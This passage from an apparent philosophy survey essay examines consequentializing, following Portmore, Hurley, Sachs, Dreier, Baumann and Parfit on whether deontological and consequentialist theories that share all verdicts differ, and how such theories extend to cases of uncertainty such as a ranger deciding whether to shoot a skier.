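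That reply seems correct. Portmore could accept it without contradicting himself, though his argument from action would lose some of its appeal. If an act were only an attempt to bring about an outcome, it would be hard to see how anything except the outcome could count against it. On the weaker view, a victim's rights can give the villain a reason to prefer that he doesn't kill her, and we can ask why those rights don't simply give him a reason not to kill her.

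### Whether Kantsequentialism is consequentialist

Portmore defends classing Kantsequentialism as a form of consequentialism, even though it begins with respect for persons, by distinguishing an act's right-maker from whatever ultimately explains why the act is right. In his blog post, he cites William Paley, an English clergyman who held the utilitarian version of theological voluntarism. For Paley, God's perfect goodness ultimately explains why we should maximize happiness, but the right-maker is God's will, and nobody doubts that this makes Paley a voluntarist. In the same way, Portmore says, the sixth person's worth ultimately explains why you shouldn't kill her, but the right-maker is how the outcomes rank. He concludes that Kantsequentialism is both consequentialist and deontological, since he defines a deontological theory as one whose constraints ultimately rest on a duty to respect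 persons.

The reader who raised the airport example agreed that Kantsequentialism is consequentialist but denied that it is deontological. That reader holds that a real deontologist thinks some right-makers are features of the situation, so Kantsequentialism only "mimics" deontology. Portmore doesn't think the labels matter much, and he accepts that others may define consequentialism in a way that excludes his theory.

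Whether the ranking is a separate step in the explanation matters more. A speed limit, for example, is a separate step in explaining why driving at 90 on a certain road is illegal. Driving at 90 is illegal because it breaks the limit, and the limit exists because speeding there is dangerous. The two steps are distinct, because driving at 90 at four in the morning, with nobody about, may be perfectly safe and still be illegal, since it breaks the limit.

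In Kantsequentialism, the corresponding test would be a case where an agent's reasons for acting conflict with her reasons for preferring. Emet thinks there are such cases, and suggests that we sometimes ought to favour an outcome that we may not bring about. On his view, you might be right to refuse to kill the sixth person and yet ought to prefer that you had killed her and the five had lived. Portmore has to deny this and hold that if it was wrong to kill her, you ought to prefer that you refused, however much you grieve for the five. He and Emet could agree about what everyone should do in every possible case and still disagree about what you should wish you had done.

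## Hurley's argument that rightness depends on the evaluation of actions

Even if Portmore can match every deontological verdict, he has to say why we should prefer his version to the original. Paul Hurley argues that the usual reasons for preferring a ranking of outcomes don't favour it, because a deontologist can satisfy them equally well by ranking actions.

In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* (2013), Hurley discusses two ideas that seem to favour consequentialism. The Compelling Idea is that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. The Explanatory Thought is that what is good explains what we ought to do. If a friend asks why she ought to take a lower-paid job, "because you ought to" doesn't answer her, but telling her what is good about taking it does. Deontologists seem to have trouble with both ideas. They sometimes forbid the act with the best outcome, and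 if nothing good explains the prohibition, it looks like a rule with no explanation.

Hurley's argument has five steps:

1. We can restate deontological theories as rankings of outcomes, but we can also restate consequentialist theories as rankings of actions, so restating a theory doesn't support either side.
2. Any advantage for the consequentialist version must therefore come from something else, and the usual candidates are the Compelling Idea and the Explanatory Thought.
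3. Both ideas are about what is good or best, and actions can be good or best as well as outcomes.
4. Deontologists can accept both ideas if the ideas are about actions.
5. So the ideas favour consequentialism only if we have already decided that they are about outcomes.

None of this shows that consequentialism is false. If Hurley is right, though, its supporters need some other argument for it.

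### Promises in a neutral ranking

A consequentialist can resist the argument most easily if she uses a single ranking for everybody. She can say that anyone who takes promises seriously should want as many of them kept as possible, and so should want Abe to break his promise if doing so would lead Bert and Carl to keep theirs.

Hurley replies that this conflates the claim that an outcome is better overall if it contains more kept promises with the claim that the right act is the one that produces the most kept promises. A deontologist can accept the first claim without the second. If she values promises because each of us has a reason to keep our own, even when others will break theirs, then in recognizing this value she already accepts a limit on promoting the best outcome.

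Hurley finds a similar argument in Bernard Williams. A utilitarian has to decide whether the ranking should reflect people's commitments to things like loyalty and truth-telling. Leaving these commitments out makes the theory "absurdly superficial and shallow". Including them means admitting that people are right to care deeply about commitments that will sometimes stop them from producing the best outcome.

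A consequentialist could answer that loyalty is valuable but gives nobody a special reason to be loyal themselves. Hurley admits that his description of these values is slanted against this reply. He thinks this is fair because he is only denying that a value's place in the ranking shows it to be compatible with consequentialism. The argument also gives consequentialists a good reason to adopt agent-relative rankings, which he agrees can accommodate constraints.

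### Rankings that do no work

Hurley worries that agent-relative rankings may lose the Explanatory Thought. If someone derives a ranking from the verdicts, as in the Footian Procedure, it will be true that Abe ought to do whatever has the highest-ranked outcome. But his duty and the reasons for it would be the same without the ranking, so Hurley calls such a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel".

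Portmore pointed out to Hurley that we may need the verdicts to discover a ranking even if the ranking explains them. Hurley accepts the correction and says that earlier drafts of his paper didn't clearly separate how we discover a ranking from what it explains.

His objection is therefore modest. The consequentializer's recipe allows rankings that explain nothing, so a theory's consequentialist counterpart need not satisfy the Explanatory Thought, though some counterparts may. Portmore tries to support his ranking with judgments about what people ought to prefer, and if those judgments don't depend on which acts are right, his ranking isn't superfluous.

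### The best action and the best outcome

The step about what "best" applies to is the most important in the argument, and Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not*, develops it by distinguishing three claims:

- **General Idea:** morality always permits us to do what's best.
- **Outcome Idea:** morality always permits the act with the best outcome.
- **Action Idea:** morality always permits the best action.

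Hurley uses "the best action" to mean the one that the agent has decisively good reasons to do. He thinks the General Idea is what people find compelling, and that consequentialists present the Outcome Idea as if it were the same thing.

The two versions give different verdicts in Abe's case. Two broken promises are worse than one, so if we rank outcomes neutrally, the Outcome Idea permits him to break his. On the Action Idea, what matters is what he has most reason to do. We commonly think that he should keep his promise, and that if Bert and Carl break theirs, we should blame them. Thomas Nagel described a similar situation by saying that what happens will be better but "I will have done something worse." So the deontologist can say that the best thing for Abe to do isn't the thing with the best outcome, and she doesn't have to make the strange claim that it can be wrong to do what's best.

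As evidence that people find the Action Idea intuitive, Hurley cites several philosophers who were writing about other questions. Allan Gibbard, for instance, thought that if we agree somebody had perfectly good and sufficient reasons for what he did, we can't go on blaming him without misunderstanding what blame is.

The Action Idea may be more controversial than this suggests. Suppose a man could steal a fortune from a stranger and never be caught. Some philosophers think he might have decisive reasons to take the money, because it would benefit him so much, even though taking it is morally wrong. They would reject the Action Idea. Hurley could retreat to the claim that people ought, all things considered, to do what it is best to do. That claim is less controversial, but he follows Derek Parfit in using "ought" for what we have decisive reasons to do, which makes the claim true almost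 by definition.

Agent-relative consequentialists can accept the Action Idea and add that the best action is always the one whose outcome ranks highest for the agent. Portmore does this, and Hurley thinks some of John Broome's remarks suggest the same view. Hurley agrees that the position is consistent, but he doesn't think the addition has any intuitive appeal of its own. He quotes David Wiggins's remark that a consequentialist who simply assumes it is "stealing the conclusion that he intends to pay for by argument".

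Annette Baier's complaint, which Hurley also quotes, helps explain why the addition needs an argument. She had thought she knew how to do many things, such as writing, walking and arguing. But if every action is a way of producing an outcome, she can do only one thing, which is to help cause various states of affairs. Portmore does argue for the addition from his teleological conception of reasons, but then his case rests on that conception and the Compelling Idea adds nothing to it.

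### Deontologizing egoism

Hurley's argument begins with a recipe that runs in the opposite direction from the consequentializer's. He takes whatever makes outcomes better or worse according to a consequentialist theory, and treats it as giving people reasons that make their actions better or worse. He proposes that we can do this for any plausible consequentialist theory, and so construct an equivalent version of deontology.

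He applies it to rational egoism, which says that people ought to do what has the best outcome for themselves. In Ann's choice, *x* leaves her with 5 units of welfare and *y* leaves her with 3. An ordinary egoist compares the outcomes, finds that *x* is better for Ann, and concludes that she ought to choose it. On the deontologized version, the extra 2 units give Ann a decisive reason to choose *x*, which makes *x* the best action, and she ought to choose it for that reason. The two versions give the same verdict whatever the numbers are.

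This version of egoism still isn't deontology in the usual sense, because it contains no constraints and Ann still owes nothing to Ben. Hurley allows that deontologizing a theory may well provide no support for deontology, but he argues that rewriting Kant then provides no support for consequentialism either.

The two cases aren't quite parallel, because an egoist can accept the deontologized version of his theory more easily than a Kantian can accept the consequentialized version of hers. The egoist already thinks that Ann's welfare gives her reasons to act, but the Kantian doesn't think that a ranking of outcomes makes lying wrong. Hurley's method therefore seems to just add a step to egoism, while the consequentializer's method produces a rival to Kant's theory. Hurley more or less agrees, since he says that consequentialists can accept his way of evaluating actions as well as their own.

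The "Kantianized" utilitarianism that Portmore describes in his encyclopedia entry is a closer parallel. It says that acts are right because they respect humanity, and that the acts that respect humanity are the ones that maximize happiness. Suppose a doctor would produce slightly more happiness by secretly killing one hospital patient than by doing anything else. The utilitarian and the Kantianizer will both say that the doctor ought to kill the patient, but the utilitarian will say this is because of the happiness, and the Kantianizer will say it is because respect for humanity requires it. The utilitarian has as much reason to reject the Kantianizer's explanation as the Kantian has to reject hers.

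### A command for every verdict

Benjamin Sachs gives a simpler construction that doesn't require the non-consequentialist to mention reasons, respect or any other right-maker. He supposes that Portmore has combined the Compelling Idea with all the verdicts we find plausible. Sachs then lists those verdicts as commands, like a very long Ten Commandments. For example, if it is impermissible to kill Jones, the list includes "Don't kill Jones".

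The commands don't rank outcomes, so anyone who accepts them can also adopt Portmore's ranking and the Compelling Idea. The resulting non-consequentialist theory has the same two attractions as Portmore's, which is why Sachs calls consequentializing a double-edged sword. It removes an objection to consequentialism, but it also shows that deontological verdicts never conflicted with the Compelling Idea.

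Sachs's argument for this wrongly assumes that consistency is transitive. He says that because the verdicts are consistent with the Compelling Idea, and the non-consequentialist theory is consistent with the verdicts, the theory must be consistent with the Compelling Idea, "by the transitivity of consistency". Abe's being at home is consistent with its being Tuesday, and its being Tuesday is consistent with his being at work, but he can't be in both places at once. Sachs doesn't need the principle for his list, which is just the verdicts written as commands. If the verdicts are consistent with the Compelling Idea, the list is too. Theories with more content than the list need to be checked one at a time, and Sachs makes an exception for theories like Ross's, which include their own claims about which outcomes are better.

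To find out what could still give consequentialism an advantage, Sachs distinguishes a *moral principle*, which gives conditions under which acts are right or wrong, from a *determination claim*, which identifies what makes them so. A contractualist might hold that an act is wrong if it violates rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She can also accept a second principle, that an act is wrong if some alternative would have had a better outcome. But if she thinks reasonable agreement is what *makes* acts wrong, she can't also say that their outcomes make them wrong, unless she allows wrongness to have two independent sources.

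A non-consequentialist therefore has to reject only the consequentialist's determination claim, and Sachs doubts that this claim is what draws people to consequentialism. Suppose Jones stalks an innocent person and kills him in cold blood. A consequentialist who says this is wrong because of the resulting state of affairs gives the right answer, but seemingly for the wrong reason.

This seems to conflict with Hurley's view that people find the Explanatory Thought attractive. But people may find it attractive to think that *something* good explains what we ought to do, and much less attractive to think that it must be a good outcome. Sachs's example counts only against the second idea.

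Sachs sets aside the possibility that people are drawn to consequentialism by a claim from outside moral theory, such as a claim about the nature of reasons, because there are too many such claims to survey. This omission matters for Portmore, whose main argument appeals to a claim of this kind.

### Which of these are theories

The constructions differ in how much they explain, as well as in which side they belong to.

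| Construction | Which acts are right | What makes them right |
|---|---|---|
| Sachs's list | Those the commands allow | No answer |
| Ranking read off the verdicts | Those with the highest-ranked outcomes | The ranking, which itself depends on the verdicts |
| Kantianized utilitarianism | Those that maximize happiness | Respect for humanity |
| Deontologized egoism | Those that are best for the agent | The agent's reasons to benefit herself |

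Sachs's list has an entry for every verdict but no determination claim, and the obvious one to add, that killing Jones is wrong because the list forbids it, is absurd. This doesn't undermine Sachs's conclusion that someone can accept the verdicts and the Compelling Idea without being a consequentialist. But it does mean that a consequentialist who offers an explanation can fairly say that the list is not a rival explanation.

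The same goes for a ranking derived only from the verdicts. It orders outcomes, whereas Sachs gives commands, and it looks more like a theory because it contains the general principle that we should bring about the highest-ranked outcome. But if one outcome ranks above another only because the act that produces it is permissible and the other act isn't, the principle adds no information beyond the list.

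Kantianized utilitarianism does have a determination claim. Its weakness is the assumption that respecting humanity and maximizing happiness always coincide. Somebody might assume this merely to make the verdicts match, but a philosopher could also argue for something like it. In *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, a review published in *Utilitas* in March 2026, Cummiskey mentions that he has argued since the 1990s that a Kantian view of the foundations of morality doesn't justify constraints. If he is right, a Kantian may be able to reach consequentialist verdicts without adopting an assumption just to match them. Copying a set of verdicts can thus yield a genuine theory, but only if there is independent reason to believe the claim that connects the right-maker to the verdicts.

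Deontologized egoism also passes this test, but it inherits its explanation from the egoism we started with.

### Dreier and the thin notion of a best action

S. Andrew Schroeder notes that Dreier can welcome deontologizing because he thinks a theory and its counterpart are the same. Hurley's 2013 argument is therefore a problem for Portmore, who thinks one version is better, but not for Dreier's claim that the versions are equivalent.

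In a passage that Hurley quotes, Dreier explains why he still prefers to consequentialize. A theory in consequentialist form is consistent with the Compelling Idea, while a form that conflicts with the idea incurs "unnecessary plausibility costs". But if people find the Action Idea compelling instead, the deontological form doesn't have this plausibility problem. Dreier can still hold that the two theories are one, but he needs another reason to prefer the consequentialist form.

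A different objection is that Hurley's "best action" explains nothing. Suppose we ask why Smith ought to help his neighbour move house. On Hurley's framework, he ought to help because helping is the best action, and it is the best action because he has decisive reasons to do it. If "ought" already means "has decisive reasons", this answer says only that Smith ought to help because he ought to help, without identifying the reasons.

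Hurley credits Sarah Stroud with making him see how thin this notion is, and says that here thinness is "a virtue rather than a vice". The Explanatory Thought is supposed to be a platitude that everybody accepts, so it must leave the controversial questions open. It allows a Kantian to say that Smith's reasons come from respect for persons, an Aristotelian to say that they come from friendship, and a consequentialist to say that they all come from the value of outcomes.

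This is a good reply if the aim is to find neutral ground. But it means that Smith's reasons, rather than the evaluation of actions, explain why an action is right. Calling the action "best" only means that those reasons are decisive, so the evaluation is as redundant as the rankings Hurley criticizes. Dreier's Compelling Idea becomes trivial if a good outcome is just one worth choosing, and Hurley's similarly becomes nearly trivial if a good action is just one we have reason to do.

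The triviality is less of a problem for Hurley than for Portmore, because Hurley doesn't use the idea to support any particular theory. But a deontologist who wants to explain constraints needs more than this idea. Hurley refers her to Barbara Herman's reading of Kant, on which the value of rational agency explains why there are constraints at all. Herman thinks constraints would be a mystery without some such value.

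### The gangster who pays for his coffee

In 2013 Hurley left the Deontic Equivalence Thesis unchallenged and asked only what follows from it. He later thought this was too generous. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, he argues that even standard theories such as Kant's and Aristotle's have no consequentialist counterparts, because no theory can both match their verdicts and be a substantive form of consequentialism.

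He uses an example of Parfit's in which a vicious gangster pays for a cup of coffee purely out of self-interest. An honest customer pays because she owes the money. If we consider only whether there was good reason to pay, both did the right thing. Hurley calls this a *reason-independent* evaluation, because it doesn't depend on the reasons for which they acted. But we can also ask whether each acted rightly in paying, and this *reason-dependent* evaluation favours only the honest customer.

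Aristotle makes both kinds of evaluation. He says that an act is just if it is the sort of thing a just person would do, but that someone who does it acts justly only if they choose it for its own sake and from a settled character. Kant similarly distinguishes a shopkeeper who merely acts in accordance with duty from one who acts from duty.

If the consequentializer ranks outcomes without considering motives, the gangster's payment ranks as high as the honest customer's, and she misses the verdict that the gangster failed to act rightly. If she includes motives, she can rank the honest payment higher. But then, Hurley argues, the best outcome is the one in which someone does what Aristotle recommends for the reasons he recommends. Her theory agrees with Aristotle's because it is Aristotle's theory, with the added claim that it's good when people follow it.

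One could make the obvious reply to the first half of the dilemma that "he didn't act rightly" criticizes the gangster, not his act. Hurley answers with a comparison to knowledge. Two people may believe the same truth, one on good evidence and the other by bad reasoning, but only the first knows it, and this assesses the belief, not just the person. He adds that people's reasons shape what they do, so the gangster might pick someone's pocket to get the money, keep the extra change if the barista made a mistake, or walk out if he noticed that the security camera was broken.

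These details help Hurley's argument less than he suggests, since a theory that ignores motives can still imply that picking pockets and leaving without paying are wrong. The hard case is where the gangster pays in full, with his own money, but scowls. Hurley thinks that the barista has a legitimate complaint about how the gangster paid, and perhaps she does. It is less clear whether her complaint is about the rightness of his act, and interpreters disagree about Kant's view. Hurley acknowledges that Mark Timmons, for one, rejects the reading of Kant he relies on, and claims only that it is plausible.

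The second half of the dilemma seems weaker. Most of us would prefer a world in which people pay their debts out of fairness to one in which they pay out of fear, and we can hold this preference without relying on Aristotle's account of acting rightly. A consequentializer could use it to explain why the gangster falls short. Her explanation might be mistaken, but it would be different from Aristotle's. Hurley has shown that a ranking can include motives and still explain nothing, but this was already true of rankings without motives.

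### *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*

Hurley's *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* (2024) brings these arguments together and tries to explain why so many philosophers find consequentialism unavoidable even though, in his view, it is "completely unacceptable". One of the two confusions he blames is the slide from "what's best" to "the best outcome", which he now sees as part of a wider assumption that everything valuable must affect our reasons through a ranking of outcomes.

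The other concerns two senses of "bringing about". When Abe keeps his promise, he brings it about that he has kept it. Every act brings about an outcome in this sense, whatever the reason for it, and Hurley calls it the *constitutive* sense. In the *rationalizing* sense, someone brings about an outcome only if its value is what gives them a reason to act. It doesn't follow that every act brings about an outcome in this second sense, because Abe's reason for keeping his promise may simply be that he made it. Nagel, although a critic of consequentialism, overlooked the difference in 1970 when he described doing an act as a "degenerate case" of promoting its occurrence.

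Hurley also looks for the source of these confusions outside ethics, in a standard theory of action on which wanting something is always wanting some proposition to be true. On that theory, wanting to go for a walk is wanting it to be true that you go for one. Hurley thinks that anyone who accepts this will find it natural to treat all reasons as reasons to produce outcomes. He uses an example from Elizabeth Anderson to show where that can lead. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so people who consider only outcomes will conclude that they have hardly any reason to vote. Hurley thinks citizens have a reason to do their share that doesn't depend on changing the result.

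In his review, Cummiskey finds the book convincing as a reply to Dreier, Portmore and other consequentializers, but he doesn't think it undermines consequentialism in general. Shelly Kagan and others have defended consequentialism by examining the proposed justifications for constraints one by one. That defence doesn't depend on the thought that it is always right to do what's best, so exposing an ambiguity in "best" doesn't affect most of it.

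Cummiskey also accuses Hurley of treating consequentialism as a method for making decisions, when its defenders since Mill have mostly treated it as an account of what makes acts right. A consequentialist can want people to keep their promises without thinking about outcomes, because promising works only if people treat their promises as binding. Philip Pettit, for example, holds that we should encourage people to be honest and loyal for the ordinary reasons. According to Cummiskey, Hurley objects that Pettit supplies reasons of the wrong kind, but never shows what is wrong with them except that they are consequentialist. This criticism is serious because Hurley himself complained that the Compelling Idea assumed what consequentialists needed to prove.

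The book's discussion of action may even help consequentialists. If the standard theory of action leads to consequentialism, as Hurley says, then philosophers who are more certain of that theory than of any claim about promises or votes have a new argument for consequentialism.

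## Choosing between theories that agree, and extending them to unsettled cases

If Portmore and a Kantian agree about every possible act, neither can refute the other with a counterexample, which is the usual way of arguing about moral theories. Critics say that utilitarianism requires a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for his organs, or that Kant would have us tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. Once both sides have adjusted their theories to agree that these acts are wrong, the objections no longer apply, but the two sides still disagree about what makes them wrong.

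Scientists sometimes face a similar problem. A passenger who knows that a signal has failed will expect her train to be late. But as Baumann points out in *Underdetermination in Science* (2025), she can't infer from a late train that a signal has failed, because the driver may be ill. W. V. Quine thought that two whole theories could contradict each other about what lies behind the observations and still fit every observation anyone could make. The observations would then *underdetermine* the choice between them. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* (2025), Baumann argues that verdicts underdetermine the choice between a moral theory and its counterpart in the same way.

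Philosophers of science distrust such pairs when someone has manufactured one of the two. André Kukla gave a recipe for this, which is to take any theory and say that it holds whenever someone is looking, but that the universe follows different laws the rest of the time. No observation could refute the result, but Kukla himself calls such theories bizarre. Consequentializing is also a recipe, and Robert Nozick dismissed something like it as gimmicky in 1974. Baumann answers that its components are respectable, since Sen and Broome had already defended them, and that many consequentializers find the new theories at least as attractive as the old ones. He still thinks that anything so simple and powerful will look too good to be true until philosophers find cases of agreement that don't come from a recipe.

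### Quine's electrons and Dreier's outcomes

Quine later tried to dissolve the problem much as Dreier does. If somebody swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new version will contain the sentence "Molecules are smaller than electrons", but nobody would think that it contradicted the original. Quine proposed that we treat any two theories that fit the same observations as we treat these two textbooks, as differing only in their words.

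In *Skeptical Repercussions*, Baumann argues that the proposal suits physics better than ethics. We learn what an electron is from theories about electrons, so if the word "electron" plays a different role in another theory, we can say it means something different there. But people have some idea of a good outcome before they learn any moral theory. When a deontologist objects that the consequentializer is wrong about which outcomes are good, she relies on that idea, and she won't agree that the two of them are merely using "good" in different senses.

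This is less decisive than it looks. S. Andrew Schroeder's deontologist, who thinks that secretly vaccinating the village would be better but wrong, takes her notion of goodness from her own theory. Portmore ranks outcomes without using the word "good".

Baumann has a stronger argument in *Going Algorithmic*, which starts from the Kantian version of utilitarianism. A consequentializer who copies Kant uses an unusually broad notion of an outcome, and perhaps a Kantian who understands that notion has little reason to disagree with her. Copying utilitarianism in Kantian terms doesn't need the broad notion, so the utilitarian can appeal to happiness and the Kantian version to respect for humanity, both in the ordinary sense. Dreier has to hold that even these two explanations differ only in wording, which he is willing to accept, though few others will be.

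### Parfit's three principles

For a case of agreement that doesn't come from a recipe, Baumann turns to Derek Parfit. In *On What Matters*, which first appeared in 2011, Parfit argued at great length that the best versions of three traditions support the same set of principles. The three theories explain rightness differently:

- **Kantian:** an act is right because it follows from principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
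- **Contractualist:** an act is right because it is allowed by some principle that nobody could reasonably reject.
- **Rule-consequentialist:** an act is right because it follows from the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

One principle might require passers-by to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond. Plausibly, everyone could rationally will its universal acceptance, nobody could reasonably reject it, and things go better if everyone accepts it. All three theories then require the rescue, each for a different reason. If the theories share all their principles, as Parfit argued, they share every verdict that follows from those principles.

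Parfit wanted this result because he was a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral truths for us to discover. Widespread moral disagreement makes people doubt that there are any. Baumann explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018) that Parfit meant the convergence to answer that doubt.

Parfit didn't reach his result by copying verdicts, and he rejected consequentializing because he thought it doesn't use goodness in any sense that common sense would recognize. So the charge of gimmickry doesn't apply to him. But his result is less secure, since it depends on the exact form of each principle, and many philosophers dispute his arguments for it. It is also narrower than it sounds, because he classed his Kantian principle as a kind of contractualism, and his consequentialism judges acts by rules, which leaves out the act-consequentialists with whom deontologists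 usually argue.

### What could break the tie

Astronomers preferred Kepler's ellipses to the older system of circles upon circles partly because ellipses were simpler, and later evidence supported the choice. Perhaps simplicity can also decide between moral theories. Baumann uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's account of simplicity, on which a simple theory derives many complicated verdicts from a few basic principles. This requires unity as well as brevity, since the principles must connect the verdicts and not just list them.

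Bentham's utilitarianism does very well by this standard because it has one principle and one kind of good. The theory built from Abe's ranking is more complicated, because it has to include everything the deontologist thought relevant. Sachs's list of commands does worst. Ross's theory is hard to score, because he names only a handful of duties but would need a very long manual to specify which duty takes priority in each conflict.

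The same caution applies to other advantages. One attraction of deontology is Kamm's idea that persons are inviolable. A deontologist can't appeal to this idea if she adopts the verdicts of a utilitarian theory that requires us to kill one person to save fifty, because her new theory requires her to violate somebody. Baumann concludes that we have to compare such theories one pair at a time, and can't assume that a theory keeps the virtues of its tradition after adopting a rival's verdicts.

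Parfit's three theories are much harder to choose between. They explain their verdicts mostly through the same principles and differ only in one claim about why those principles hold. The three versions of that claim look about equally simple. The Compelling Idea doesn't favour the consequentialist theory, because rule-consequentialism sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome. Baumann thinks it highly likely that the three theories tie.

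A more ordinary way to choose is to ask whether the proposed right-maker exists and whether it can explain anything. An atheist can reject theological voluntarism, even a version that agrees with utilitarianism about every act, without examining its verdicts or counting its principles. For Parfit's contractualism, the question is whether reasonable rejection can explain wrongness. If people can reasonably reject a principle permitting torture only on the ground that torture is wrong, then reasonable rejection can't be what makes torture wrong. The contractualist has to show that people's objections to the principle, such as that it exposes them to terrible pain, don't presuppose that torture is wrong. Arguments like these are seldom conclusive, but they give us some reason to prefer one theory over another when their verdicts agree.

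### Whether we should stop believing the explanations

Baumann draws a sceptical argument from all this, which he presented in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (2022) and develops in *Skeptical Repercussions*. He adapts it from a standard argument against scientific realism:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
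3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should withhold belief.
4. So we should withhold belief in even our best moral theories.

A sceptic about science has to find ties between theories in physics, chemistry, biology and so on, because a tie in one field threatens very little. But a moral theory usually claims to cover all of morality, so, as Baumann points out, a sceptic about ethics needs only one tie, provided it is between the best theories.

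Someone might resist the third premise by keeping her own view even though equally well-informed people reject it. Baumann's reply draws on the philosopher Crispin Wright. When archaeologists disagree about an ancient site, one of them may have seen evidence before rain washed it away. A Kantian can't similarly claim that a contractualist missed some evidence or used worse instruments. Nor can she blame the disagreement on his mistakes about particular cases, because they agree about all of those. Baumann thinks that if she simply claims to see that her explanation is right, she is asking us to take her word for it.

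That seems fair against a bare claim to insight. The second premise is much less secure, as Baumann recognizes. He doesn't claim that Parfit has found the best theories, and he calls it "a big if". The atheist's rejection of voluntarism also shows that two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ greatly in how believable they are.

Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only explanations. Someone who can't decide among Parfit's three theories should still wade into the pond, since all three require it. She may reasonably become more confident that she should, but less confident that she knows why.

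This leads Baumann to question how moral philosophers often justify studying rival theories. They say that it matters what we do, and that the theories require different acts. That justification fails if, and only if, the best theories agree about every act.

### Agreement in every case and agreement so far

For most of his argument, Baumann assumes that it does. He adopts an ideal that Richard Brandt described in 1959, that a moral theory should be *complete*, meaning that its principles, given the facts, entail every true moral verdict. Two complete theories with the same verdicts agree even about situations nobody has imagined. Baumann allows that some theories fall short of this ideal. T. M. Scanlon, for example, deliberately restricted his contractualism, which Parfit drew on, to what we owe to each other.

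Baumann then considers someone who copies a complete theory without knowing all its verdicts, such as its verdict on how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence. If a deontologist has copied a consequentialist theory's known verdicts as a list, the list won't cover this case. If she has replaced the list with duties like Ross's, they may give an answer, but it may not match the original theory's, because nobody chose the weights of those duties with this case in mind. She can always copy the new verdict, and Baumann says this will at least restore agreement. He thinks the consequentializer is better off because her ranking includes every feature that the original theory treats as relevant, so her theory will agree with the original in new cases without further copying.

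This is too generous to the consequentializer. She also needs the right weights and the right way of combining them, and the verdicts she started from may not determine either. Her task is harder if the original theory is incomplete, because then there may be no verdict, even an unstated one, for her to match. Most actual theories are incomplete. Philosophers state them for a limited range of cases, usually ones in which everyone knows all the facts, and somebody has to work out what they imply about the rest.

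### A 4 percent chance of killing an innocent person

Suppose a theory forbids killing an innocent person unless more than 100 lives are at stake. The ban does not cover people who are trying to commit murder, and otherwise the theory requires us to save as many lives as we can. A consequentializer can match it by counting the killing of an innocent person as minus 100, the killing of a would-be murderer as 0, and each life saved as plus 1, with ties going against killing. Killing an innocent person to save five then scores minus 95, below the 0 for doing nothing, while killing one to save 101 scores plus 1. As long as the facts are certain, the theory and the ranking agree.

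In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill the people below. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may not know the danger. Suppose five people are below, and a ranger with a rifle thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the skier is innocent.

The original theory doesn't cover chances, so we have to extend it. One way is to use *expected value*, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Shooting saves five lives whether or not the skier is innocent, which is worth plus 5, and a 4 percent chance of minus 100 is worth minus 4. The total is plus 1, so the ranger ought to shoot. Another way is to forbid killing anyone whose chance of being innocent is above 1 percent, with the same exception when more than 100 lives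 are at stake. On this version, the ranger must not shoot.

| Chance that the skier is innocent | Lives at stake | By expected value | By the 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | +5, shoot | Shoot |
| 0.5% | 5 | +4.5, shoot | Shoot |
| 4% | 5 | +1, shoot | Don't shoot |
| 6% | 5 | −1, don't shoot | Don't shoot |
| 40% | 50 | +10, shoot | Don't shoot |
| 100% | 50 | −50, don't shoot | Don't shoot |
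| 100% | 101 | +1, shoot | Shoot |

In the rows where the chance is 0 or 100 percent, both versions agree with the original theory, and they would for any number of lives. We therefore can't choose between the two versions by using verdicts about cases where the facts are certain.

The explanation of those verdicts can help settle cases that the verdicts themselves leave open. If killing an innocent person is wrong because it makes the outcome as much worse as 100 deaths would, it is natural to treat a 4 percent chance of killing one like four deaths. But suppose it is wrong because each person has a claim not to be killed, which people lose only by trying to kill others. The ranger then needs good enough evidence that the skier has lost his claim, and the number of people below does not affect how good the evidence is. Courts reason this way when they require as much proof in a trial for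 five murders as in a trial for one. Someone who thinks like this will find the fifth row of the table especially hard to accept, since it has the ranger shoot a man who is 40 percent likely to have done nothing wrong.

How the theory formulates its exception for saving more than 100 lives also matters. On Kamm's approach, the constraint is an absolute ban on killing an innocent person to save 100 people or fewer. It contains no value of minus 100 for the ranger to multiply by 4 percent.

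None of this refutes the Deontic Equivalence Thesis. If the deontologist adopts the 1 percent limit, the consequentializer can copy it by assigning minus 100 to shooting anyone who, on the ranger's evidence, is more than 1 percent likely to be innocent. The two theories then agree about the skier. But she can assign that value only after the deontologist has decided the skier's case, and the deontologist decides it by thinking about why killing is wrong.

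### Trouble for the limit

Jackson and Smith use the skier to argue against deontologists who accept absolute constraints. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, then even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so is infinitely bad. The ranger could therefore never shoot, no matter how strong the evidence was or how many people were below.

A limit avoids this, but Jackson and Smith think it leads to a different problem. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes are each about to kill five people, and each has a 0.8 percent chance of being innocent. Under the 1 percent limit, the ranger may shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 1.6 percent, so the limit seems to forbid the two shots if we count them as a single act. Expected value permits both the individual shots and the pair, because each shot scores plus 4.2 and the pair scores plus 8.4.

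The deontologist can answer that the limit applies to each skier separately. Each has his own claim against the ranger, and the evidence against one doesn't get weaker because somebody else is on the next slope. This is a good answer for someone who explains the constraint by the claims of individual people. Someone who thinks its point is that the ranger should keep his own record free of innocent deaths can't give this answer, because two shots put that record at greater risk than one. Again the two explanations agree about every case without uncertainty but support different ways of applying the same limit.

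### Using a ranking to calculate what deontology implies

To deal with cases like the skier's, Lazar restates his deontological theory as a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2017 statement that his interest in the method is "purely instrumental". He first matches the ranking to his theory's verdicts about cases where the facts are certain, then uses *decision theory*, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to extend it to cases where they are uncertain.

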